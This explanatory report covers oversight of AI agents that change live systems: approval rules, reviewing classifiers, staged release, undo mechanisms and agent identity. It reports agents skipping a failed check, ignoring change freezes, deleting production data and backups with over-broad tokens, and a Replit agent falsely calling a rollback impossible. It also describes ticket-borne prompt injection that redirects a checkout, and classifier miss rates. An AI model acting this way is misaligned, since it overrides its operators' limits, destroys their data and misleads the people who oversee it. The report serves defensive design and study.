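The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. An attacker who uses a ticket to persuade the agent to redirect the checkout can also use it to persuade the agent that the redirection is routine. Agents sometimes work around controls even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried it with an option that skips the check.

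The shop's rules should therefore determine the class from the tool call, its target and the current state of the servers, regardless of what the agent writes about the action. The agent may ask for more review than the rules require, but never for less. It also shouldn't be able to declare an emergency, because someone could then shorten the approval just by writing in a ticket that the checkout is down. An engineer can declare one, as can an outside monitor that regularly places test orders.

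Separation of duties is easy to get wrong when an agent does the work. If an engineer asks the agent to raise the time limit and then approves the change it submits, the change record contains two names, but nobody independent of the request has examined the change. The approver must be someone other than the agent and the person who gave it the task. The agent must also be unable to use any account that can approve changes.

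The agencies also suggest separating duties between agents, with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". At the shop, a reader could study tickets and logs without permission to edit anything, while an actuator edits the load balancer and never sees a ticket. A planted instruction would reach the actuator only if the reader passed it on. To make that harder, the reader should fill in fixed fields, such as the server and the fault, rather than write free text.

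### When a second agent counts as a reviewer

The agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by several agents and a human for actions with high stakes. They also warn that a compromised agent can exploit the trust between agents and the way they reach consensus. Requiring a second agent's approval adds protection only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

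Suppose the maintenance agent proposes a harmful edit in 2% of cases and a reviewing agent misses 10% of harmful edits. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, harmful edits get through in 0.2% of cases. If both use the same model and read the same misleading ticket, the reviewer might miss 60% of harmful edits, which raises the rate to 1.2%. Using a different model for the reviewer helps, but both models can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same false statement.

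Anthropic tried to make its reviewer independent mainly by limiting what it reads. In manual mode, its coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, now the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, a second model makes most of these decisions by classifying actions as safe or dangerous. This classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action, or the results of tool calls, where planted instructions usually arrive. When Anthropic included the explanations and results in a test, the classifier did worse. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

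The classifier works in two stages, a quick filter and then a more careful check of whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly labelled it as approved by the user. For example, it treated the approval of one action as permission for a similar one.

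The shop would have to adapt this design, because no user gives instructions at night and the task arrives as a ticket. If the reviewing agent treated the ticket as the user's request, a customer's complaint would carry the authority of the operations team. Instead, the reviewing agent should compare the proposed action with the team's written rules, and the only facts it receives should come directly from the servers.

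Once the shop has tested it on planted errors, a reviewing agent with a different model, separate inputs and its own credentials can reasonably serve as the second reviewer for moderate-risk changes, such as the longer time limit. A person should still approve a new address for the checkout. For many actions, an ordinary program is a better reviewer than either an agent or a person. For example, a rule that accepts only addresses on the shop's own list would block the redirection regardless of what a ticket contained.

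### What the approver needs to see

If an approval request contains only the agent's own summary, the approver has to trust the agent whose change is under review. For the redirected checkout, the summary might read "Update the checkout address following the migration described in the ticket." That sounds routine, and the agent may have accurately reported what it read, so the approver also needs facts taken directly from the systems concerned.

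| What the approver needs | What it would show in this case | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command | The configuration line before and after the edit | Load balancer |
| Target | All checkout traffic, sent to an address the shop doesn't own | Load balancer and the shop's list of servers |
| Expected effect | Every customer enters card details on an outside machine | A trial run on the test copy |
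| Evidence | A paragraph written by a customer, with no matching change record | Ticket system and change records |
| Undo plan | The old line is ready to restore, but stolen card details are lost | Saved baseline and the operations team |

With this information, an attentive engineer could reject the request in under a minute. Any approval should cover only the exact command and target shown on the screen.

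If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the second command shows little more than the script's name. Anthropic tells its classifier to judge the script's contents, and a human approver needs to see them too. The approver should also know how the agent chose its target. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

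The approval screen should be separate from the agent's chat. MCP includes a function called elicitation that lets an agent ask a person for more information during a task. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that this function can also be used to request passwords, which would let the agent impersonate the user. Staff who are used to answering the agent's questions may not notice when it asks for too much.

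### How much reviewing people can do

Suppose a large company runs many agents that together perform 1,200 actions an hour, and its rules send 2% of those actions to a person for approval. At five minutes each, the 24 requests an hour occupy two reviewers full time. If the rules send 10%, the 120 requests an hour occupy ten. Someone has to review requests at night and on weekends too. Covering one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so the company needs more than eight reviewers at 2% and 42 at 10%, without allowing for holidays and illness.

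Two reviewers would also fall behind in practice, because requests arrive in bursts and reviewers without spare time never clear the backlog. A third reviewer would reduce the average wait to just over two minutes, assuming random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times.

A more cautious filter sends more harmless actions to reviewers. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. At 1,200 actions an hour, that would produce about 100 false alarms an hour and require more than eight reviewers. Both stages together flagged only 0.4%, or about five an hour, but they missed 17% of the 52 real dangerous actions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

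The shop has a different problem, which is that someone has to be awake to review requests. Its agent handles about 20 tickets a night, and perhaps two of them lead to a request, so the ten minutes of review is manageable. If nobody answers, the request should expire and the agent should leave the setting alone.

### Consent fatigue and flight plans

In August 2026, NIST warned that heavy reliance on human approval creates a severe risk of consent fatigue, its term for approval fatigue. It compared the problem to attacks on multifactor authentication in which a criminal with a stolen password triggers repeated login notifications until the account owner approves one to make them stop. If people start approving an agent's requests in a similarly reflexive way, the record lists someone as responsible for an action they never considered.

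NIST points to approved "flight plans", which some AI providers are developing, as one possible remedy. A person approves a whole course of action in advance instead of each step. To fix a slow checkout, the maintenance agent might propose taking server 2 out of rotation, restarting its service, waiting for three successful test requests and putting it back. The engineer approves this plan once. If the server fails a test request, the plan no longer applies and the agent must ask for approval again.

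A flight plan is like a standard change that the shop approves for a single occasion. It suits familiar repairs, but it is harder to write when the agent must first find the fault, because the later steps depend on what the agent finds. A plan to "fix whatever is wrong with server 2" would reduce the number of requests but remove most of the control. NIST offers no evidence on how well flight plans work.

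### What people do with permission requests

Anthropic has published some of the few measurements of approval behaviour. It first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they look at plans more critically than permission prompts. However, a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, so the difference doesn't prove that people are better at finding dangers in plans.

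The 97% figure doesn't measure how often people fail either, because most prompts concern harmless commands that even a perfect reviewer would approve. To measure failures, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The text was fake, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals.

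Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

A tired human reviewer adds very little to an automated check. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have caught 943, barely more than the classifier alone.

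The study has limits, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own code, so they had less to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Most importantly, a developer who sees dozens of short prompts during a project is in a different position from an engineer who receives one documented request about the checkout, and the study provides little evidence about the engineer's situation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

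Data from real sessions also support the experiment's result, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and a model rather than a person graded the harm. Too many prompts also lead people to avoid approval altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

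A simple calculation shows where a weak reviewer is still worth having. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss it would cause, *c* the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches and *r* the cost of one review. Review pays for itself if

$$p \cdot L \cdot c > r$$

Suppose five minutes of an engineer's time costs $5. If 2% of restarts go wrong and each failure costs $50, even a perfect reviewer saves only $1 per restart. If one in 1,000 new checkout addresses is fraudulent and the loss is $200,000, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the fraudulent addresses saves about $27 per request, and one who catches 89% saves $178. The shop should require approval for any change that could ruin it, whatever the formula gives, because averages are a poor guide to losses that large.

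### Whether approval boards reduce failures

After a bad change, many organisations add another approval. DORA, a Google research programme on how teams develop and release software, has tested whether this helps. Its *State of DevOps 2019* compared technology professionals' survey answers about their approval process with their teams' performance. It distinguished formal approval by an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, from a light process that the team understands well.

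Respondents with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. The researchers found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes. They did find support for the idea that more approvals slow teams down, which leads the teams to release larger batches less often and makes more of their changes fail. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

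These are correlations in a survey. DORA's *Survey Questions* shows the statements behind them, for example that an external body must approve production changes before deployment. An organisation may introduce a board because it has many failures, which would produce the same pattern. DORA's performance measures also include speed, and waiting for a board takes time almost by definition. The finding on failed changes is therefore more informative than the factor of 2.6, although finding no benefit in a survey doesn't rule one out.

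Two other surveys had partly similar results. Perforce (2020) reported that firms with highly traditional approvals were nine times more likely to have very inefficient change management, which is again evidence about speed more than safety. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found no link between sending every change to a board and better availability or fewer failures, but it did find a strong link between effective change management and availability. Forrester points out that DORA compared central with decentralised approval and did not test whether organisations need a change process at all.

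DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, recommends review by a colleague on the team, supported by automated tests, which still satisfies separation of duties. It advises against treating all changes equally, because that leaves people too little time for the risky ones, and says the normal process should be fast enough for emergencies. The board would coordinate teams and improve the process. At the shop, that means the board approves the table of classes and its conditions, while the engineer on duty approves individual requests.

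This advice only partly applies to agents. It relies on colleagues who know the system and can question the author of a change, and on small changes being safer. O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* explains that small changes are easier to review and do less damage when they fail. An agent's changes are usually small, but they can add up before anyone has looked at the first, as the two server removals show.

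### AI use and delivery stability

DORA's more recent data give a reason for stronger controls. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*. Among people with similar traits, environments and processes, those who used, relied on and trusted AI more reported that their teams delivered more software, but that delivery was less stable, with more failed changes and unplanned fixes.

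In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput. In 2025, adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. The 2025 estimates use a standardised scale, so they can't be compared with the 2024 figures to tell whether the instability problem has grown. DORA also checked whether faster delivery makes instability less harmful, for example because teams fix errors sooner, and found no sign that it does.

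The survey covers a single point in time and relies on people's reports of their own work. Most respondents used AI as an assistant, mainly to write code, and the results don't separate out agents that change live systems. Google Cloud (2025) explains the results by suggesting that AI increases the number of changes and exposes weak testing, version control and feedback. If that is right, better tests would help more than requiring more approvals, but the survey didn't compare the two.

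According to Entrepreneur's opinion piece *AI Is Accelerating Software Development*, the analytics firm Faros AI found in data from company systems that incidents per merged code change had more than tripled over two years, while changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Less review may have contributed to the incidents, but the two figures alone cannot establish that.

### The dispute over constant human involvement

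At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, US officials disagreed about whether a person must always be involved in an agent's work (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said that the "human has always to be in the loop" and that his agency was taking this approach. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited support from contractors. He preferred to let agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

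The two positions may be closer than they sound, because "in the loop" can mean approving every action or supervising the work as a whole. If Phogat meant every action, the review-load calculation supports Rojas. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each of the 1,200 actions an hour, the company would need 100 reviewers working at any moment, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that they would soon miss most of what they were meant to catch. But Rojas's argument was based on a lack of staff, which doesn't by itself make an unsupervised action safe. An agency without enough staff to review a dangerous action can instead deny the agent permission to take it.

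Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes a middle course for government agencies, a "human-on-the-loop" model in which the system runs by itself while people observe and intervene when necessary. It combines this model with defined decision points and approvals. For the maintenance agent, observation is enough for restarts and single removals, since an engineer who notices a mistake ten minutes later can still correct it. A new checkout address needs approval beforehand, because customers would send their card details to the attacker during those ten minutes.

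## Testing, limiting and undoing the agent's changes

An approved change can still go wrong. Suppose the engineer on duty has approved the maintenance agent's request to raise the load balancer's time limit from two seconds to five. The shop can introduce the new limit in stages, so that a mistake affects few customers before someone notices it.

### From preview to full release

| Stage | What happens | What it can catch | What it can miss |
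|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | The load balancer checks the new configuration without loading it | A misspelt setting, or an extra line that changes the checkout address | How the checkout behaves with the new limit |
| Test copy | The harness applies the limit, and the team slows down or stops a test server | A failed server that stays in rotation | Effects of real traffic and real payments |
| One live server | The new limit applies to about a quarter of customers | Slow pages and failed payments | Rare faults, and effects that need all four servers |
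| Health check | A program outside the agent compares results with limits the team chose beforehand | A measurable decline | Anything it doesn't measure, such as stolen card details |
| Wider release | The other servers follow one at a time | Problems that grow with each server | Faults that first appear days later |

A preview, often called a dry run, goes out of date if someone else edits the configuration before the agent applies its change. The load balancer should reject the agent's change if its current configuration no longer matches the one the preview was based on.

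The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend testing agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before they work in production. The shop's test copy serves this purpose, but it may have two servers instead of four, a small database and a dummy payment service that always replies at once. The slow replies that prompted the change may never occur there. The test copy protects the real shop only if nothing in it, including stored passwords, gives access to production.

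A canary release puts a change on one live server first to test it with real traffic. How much the shop learns depends on how many checkouts that server handles. Suppose 1% of checkouts normally fail and the new limit would double that rate. Over 300 checkouts, the shop would expect three failures with the old limit and six with the new one, but six or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the new limit made no difference. Over 3,000 checkouts, the expected numbers are 30 and 60, and chance would not plausibly explain 60 failures. The canary stage should therefore last for a set number of checkouts rather than a set time.

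A partial release can also cause a fault that neither the old configuration nor the new one would cause if every server used it. If a slow database delays every server's reply to four seconds, the load balancer drops the three servers that still have the two-second limit and sends all customers to the fourth.

The health check should use a measure that the change doesn't distort. A longer limit keeps slow servers in rotation by design, so the number of servers in rotation would look better even if customers were worse off. The shop should count completed payments and measure waiting times instead. If the results are poor, or if no result arrives within ten minutes, the release program restores the old limit without input from the agent.

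### Rollback, backups and compensation

A rollback is enough to undo the new time limit, but other mistakes need a different remedy:

- **Restoring from backup** replaces lost or damaged data with a saved copy. A restart might interrupt a write and corrupt the file in which a server keeps unfinished orders. If the last copy dates from 2 a.m. and the damage occurs at 8 p.m., the shop loses 18 hours of entries.
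- **A compensating action** offsets something that the shop cannot reverse. If a restart makes the checkout charge a customer twice, staff can refund the second payment, but the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) traces this use of compensation to the saga pattern, which database researchers described in 1987. A saga divides a long task into steps and gives each step an action that offsets it. If the fourth step fails, the system offsets the third, then the second, then the first.

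Disclosing data cannot be undone. If the agent sends an outside company a log that contains customers' addresses, the shop can delete its own copy and ask the company to do the same, but the company has still seen the addresses. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes a standard way to declare how reversible each tool call is, therefore does not treat a restored local file as proof that a disclosure is undone. If the log contains a password, the shop can change the password, which prevents later misuse but does not reverse any misuse that has already happened.

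### Separate authority over backups

A backup is of little use if the mistake that destroys the data can destroy the backup too. Keeping the two on different machines isn't enough if one credential can delete both.

A reported data loss at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, shows how this can happen. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and volume-level backups in one call to its hosting company, Railway. A summary on Bubbles adds that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to delete a storage volume. In an unrelated file it found an access token that PocketOS used to manage domain names. The token also allowed its holder to delete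 production storage.

According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. He said that Railway's interface required no confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Nearly all of this is one party's account, and some of it depends on what the agent said about its own actions. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution for that reason, and also reports that the data was eventually recovered. The AI Incident Database's entry, with the report *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), also describes the deletion as reported rather than established.

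If Crane's account is right, a token limited to domain names would have prevented the deletion, and a backup under another account would have made it much less serious. A confirmation prompt might not have helped, because the agent could have confirmed the deletion itself.

The account that writes the shop's nightly backups should not have permission to delete or overwrite them. Only a separate administrator account should be able to do that, and no agent, script or test server should have its password. Deletions could take effect after seven days to give someone time to notice and cancel them. The team should also practise restoring the data, since a damaged backup may look fine until someone tries to restore it.

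### Change freezes and approval rules

Many online shops freeze changes before a big sale, when an outage would cost the most. An agent told to "make no changes until Monday" may still make one to resolve a ticket about failed payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to achieve their goals, and they recommend constraints that agents cannot override.

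The best-known example is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of an application that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building with it. Lemkin reported that he had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes without his permission. After the deletion, the agent wrote that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, but the details of the conversation come from Lemkin. Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, and said it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss but not change anything.

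On Friday evening, the shop can enforce a freeze by withdrawing the agent's permission to edit the load balancer and restart services, while leaving its permission to read logs. Any change the agent attempts then fails, whatever it has concluded. An engineer keeps access for emergencies. The freeze has to cover every credential the agent can reach and any scheduled job it set up earlier. The token in the PocketOS case would have kept working under a freeze that applied only to the agent's own account.

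An agent's permissions also need to enforce its approval rules, as an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 suggests. The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, attributed the outage to Amazon's coding agent Kiro. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, the employees said Kiro was working autonomously and chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to the 13-hour outage. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but this time it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

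Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. An AWS spokesperson told CRN that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). Amazon says in a rebuttal quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions. It also denies that a second event affected AWS. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

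Both sides agree that an interruption occurred and that someone had set the permissions wrongly. The claim that Kiro decided to delete the environment comes from anonymous sources, while Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in clearing it of blame. Both explanations could be true. Amazon argues that the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. That is true of the permissions, but it doesn't explain why Kiro would have chosen to delete the environment.

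In March 2026 Amazon published a second rebuttal, this time about outages on its shopping site. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. But it conceded that its systems had let an engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have, which limited release is meant to prevent.

### GoEX: undo as an alternative to prior approval

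Researchers have tried to build undo into the software that runs an agent's actions. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX*, an early proposal, that people often find it easier to judge a result than code they haven't run. GoEX therefore carries out the action first and then lets the user keep or undo it. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, the system relies on "damage confinement", which limits what the agent can do. A user might let the agent read emails but not send them.

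For databases and files, GoEX offers two kinds of undo:

- **Reversal.** The model writes a second command that is supposed to cancel the first. Other users can keep working in the meantime, but the model may get the command wrong. GoEX tests the pair of commands in an isolated container, on a small copy of the database structure that the model also creates.
- **Versioning.** The database holds the change open until the user accepts it, or the version control program Git keeps the earlier files. This gives a firm guarantee of return, but it costs performance and storage.

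For web services, developers can supply a table of actions and their undo commands. Without this table, the model proposes an undo command and GoEX records whether it worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong at most once. One wrong command may be acceptable for a chat message, but it can ruin a production database.

The damage confinement is also basic. GoEX searches the user's request for the name of a service and releases the matching credential. If the shop passed tickets to such a system as requests, a customer could trigger the release of the load balancer's credential just by mentioning the load balancer. Patil and colleagues present a design, but they leave questions open and don't measure how often undo works.

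### STRATUS and the no-regression rule

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of undo on repairs in *STRATUS*, a system that handles faults in cloud services without human intervention, much like the maintenance agent. It has separate agents to detect faults, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access, and an ordinary program decides which agent runs next.

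Its safety rule, "transactional no-regression", is that the system must never end up in a worse state than the one in which STRATUS found it. STRATUS scores the severity of a state *s* as

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service commitments and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* are positive, and a complete outage scores infinity. Each repair then follows three steps:

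1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It calculates the score again. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest, until the recorded state is back.

Every attempt either leaves the score no higher or restores the earlier state, so no series of attempts can end above the starting score. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the change stays. In another, a faulty software version raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15.

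The guarantee depends on undoing changes exactly and on only one agent making changes at a time. STRATUS rejects commands it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. The lock applies only to STRATUS's own agents, so an engineer who edits the same setting during a repair could lose her work if the repair fails.

The rule also doesn't protect customers during a repair. In the first example, they experience the rise to 18 even though the repair ends well. It doesn't cover harm that the score leaves out, either. If the maintenance agent redirected the checkout to an attacker, all four servers might stay healthy with no alerts, and STRATUS would keep the change. *POLAR* (2026) criticizes STRATUS for building its undo sequence from the commands it has already run, because nobody can inspect that sequence beforehand.

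The researchers tested STRATUS on emulated cloud services with planted faults. On the 13 repair problems in the benchmark AIOpsLab, using the model GPT-4o, they compared the full system with two reduced versions:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
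| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped little unless the system first undid the previous failed attempt. The best agent compared with STRATUS solved six problems and took 223 seconds on average. On another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of the 18 repair problems (50%), while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%.

With so few problems, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The ITBench result also shows how a test can differ from production. In eight problems, the planted fault disappeared once the affected component restarted, so STRATUS succeeded by restarting components one by one. This may account for most of its nine successes. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work on lasting faults, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

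### Newer systems

Few studies of agents include a way to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reviews reliability practices for agent applications, including rollback. It found that the evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, and it identified only one study of such applications in production.

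*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) has developers declare in advance which action offsets which, so that the model doesn't have to invent an undo command when a task fails. The system logs what the agent does. If the task becomes impossible to complete, a program goes through the log backwards and runs the matching offsetting actions. Someone has to write a suitable offsetting action for every tool.

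*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays the effects of an agent's actions instead of undoing them afterwards. It puts file changes in a private copy, holds messages and other external actions in an outbox, and checks the whole sequence before releasing anything. Steps that look normal individually can be harmful together. For example, an agent could disclose a password by reading a log that contains it, summarising the log and posting the summary in a staff chat.

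The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risk. Without protection, the harmful action went through in all 45. Their versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of how Cordon would handle unfamiliar attacks. Cordon also can't take back a message once it has left the outbox. The maintenance agent could use Cordon for messages and configuration files, but the agent often has to restart a real service to find out whether the restart helps.

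Better tools may not reduce damage to other systems. In *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot with agents that configure networks, more structured interfaces made the agents more reliable but didn't change the rate of collateral damage. The pilot used at most 20 runs per level, too few to rule out a modest effect. The separation between customers' networks limited the possible damage.

### When the agent doesn't know what it has done

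An agent can undo a change only if it knows the change took place. Suppose an agent tells a load balancer to remove the slowest server from rotation. The load balancer does so, but the connection fails before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent assumes the command failed and repeats it, so the load balancer removes a second server.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents handle such lost confirmations in 12 simulated tasks, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database. Each pair of runs included one normal run and one with the fault. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases where the matching normal run had succeeded. Agents that simply retried duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Newer models using simple retries were no better, with recovery rates of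 21% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 22% for GLM-5.2.

The most effective remedy was for servers to detect repeated requests. Each request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the agent repeats the request. A server that recognises the key returns the earlier result instead of acting again. The two newer models recovered without duplicates in 97% of cases when the servers in all 12 tasks did this, and in 33% when only some servers did.

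In four tasks where a change stopped halfway, neither simple retries nor keys led to any recoveries, while checking the system's state before retrying worked in 26% of cases. The experiments involved one fault at a time and none during the undo itself, so recovery in production could be harder.

The shop can avoid some of these problems by choosing which commands to give the agent. "Set server 2 to out of rotation" has the same result however often the agent sends it, unlike "remove the slowest server". If a confirmation goes missing, the harness should read the load balancer's current configuration before it lets the agent try again.

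## Giving each agent an identity and limited authority

According to published accounts, the PocketOS deletion and the Kiro outage both involved credentials that allowed more than the task required. The shop therefore has to decide which identity the maintenance agent uses to contact the load balancer and what that identity is allowed to do.

### Why an agent is neither an employee nor a service account

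Companies usually give people personal accounts and programs service accounts. A personal account depends on the employee having a manager and on the personnel department reporting when she leaves, and neither arrangement exists for an agent. Kantara, an industry group for digital identity, tried to extend its list of human identity risks to agents and found that agents needed a separate list. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* explains that people can create agents without any standard process for issuing credentials. An agent may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and anyone who runs it can make thousands of copies.

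A service account suits a program that makes the same calls every night, because an administrator can read the code and permit exactly those calls. The maintenance agent chooses its calls as it works, so an administrator is tempted to permit anything it might need. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing assistant that runs under an existing service account because the team is short of time. Within two weeks, it has placed orders beyond its authority and changed suppliers' bank details, which the finance system approved automatically. No named person is responsible for the assistant.

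Lending the agent an engineer's login creates different problems. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, points out that the log then shows only that the engineer's account opened a system. She may have opened it herself, or the agent may have done so at her request or by a route she never expected. The shop loses non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if that person denies it. The agent also gains all the engineer's other permissions, so if she can approve changes, it could approve its own. The shop also can't lock out the agent without locking her out.

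A coding agent on a developer's laptop often runs under the developer's local account, so the computer treats the agent's commands as the developer's, even if the agent doesn't have the password. NIST recommends running such agents in a hardened harness or a sandbox.

### One credential from registration to retirement

The alternative is an identity that belongs to the agent alone. One way to create it is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities, together with SPIRE, the software that puts it into practice. The maintenance agent's credential would go through five stages:

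1. **Registration.** The operations team enters the agent under a unique name, with an owner, a purpose, an approved version and an end date. A standard called SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) can create the matching accounts in the four systems.
2. **Proof of the software.** When the harness starts, it contacts a small SPIRE program on the same machine. That program has already proved to a central server which machine it runs on. It now asks the operating system which program is calling and compares the answer, such as the fingerprint of the software package, with the registration.
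3. **Issue.** If the details match, the harness receives a certificate that is valid for an hour. Other systems can verify the certificate without a shared password.
4. **Renewal.** SPIRE replaces the certificate before it expires. If the team has deleted the registration in the meantime, no replacement arrives.
5. **Retirement.** The team deletes the registration and the four accounts, along with any keys and scheduled jobs the agent has left behind.

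SPIFFE lets an agent start without a stored secret. A conventional harness reads an API key from a file, and anyone who copies the file can use the key. NIST warns that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Some of the shop's older systems may accept only API keys. For those systems, a gateway can hold the key and accept only requests that come with the agent's certificate.

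The second stage identifies only the harness. It does not verify the model, which runs on the provider's computers, or the memory, which changes every night. If the team includes the agent's instructions and model version in the software package, a change to either alters the fingerprint and requires a new registration. An instruction planted in a ticket does not change anything SPIRE can measure, so an agent manipulated this way keeps its valid certificate.

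If an agent's one-hour certificate renews automatically forever, the agent has permanent access, so its registration needs an end date. Kantara lists several risks of neglect: identities that outlive their agent, dormant credentials that an attacker can revive, and "identity drift", where an agent gains new abilities while its authorisation stays the same. The owner should confirm each registration every few months, and the shop must appoint a new owner when the old one leaves.

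### What token exchange and proof of possession add

The certificate shows which program is calling, but not whom it acts for or what it may do. To establish these, the shop can use OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where people allow an app to read their calendar. An authorisation server issues the program an access token, a digital pass to present to another system. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that MCP already uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents.

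Suppose an engineer asks the maintenance agent to repair server 2. She has signed in, so the harness holds a token in her name. With OAuth token exchange, the harness sends this token and proof of its own identity to the authorisation server and requests a new token for the load balancer. The authorisation server checks both, applies the shop's rules and returns a token that identifies the agent as acting on the engineer's behalf. The load balancer can then log both names.

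The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, published token exchange as RFC 8693 in 2020. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the engineer. The shop has to forbid this in its own policy, because it would bring back the problem of the borrowed login. The standard defines how to request and describe the new token, but leaves the authorisation server to decide what the agent is allowed to do.

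An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which means that whoever holds it can use it, like cash. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), published as RFC 9449 in 2023, ties the token to a private key:

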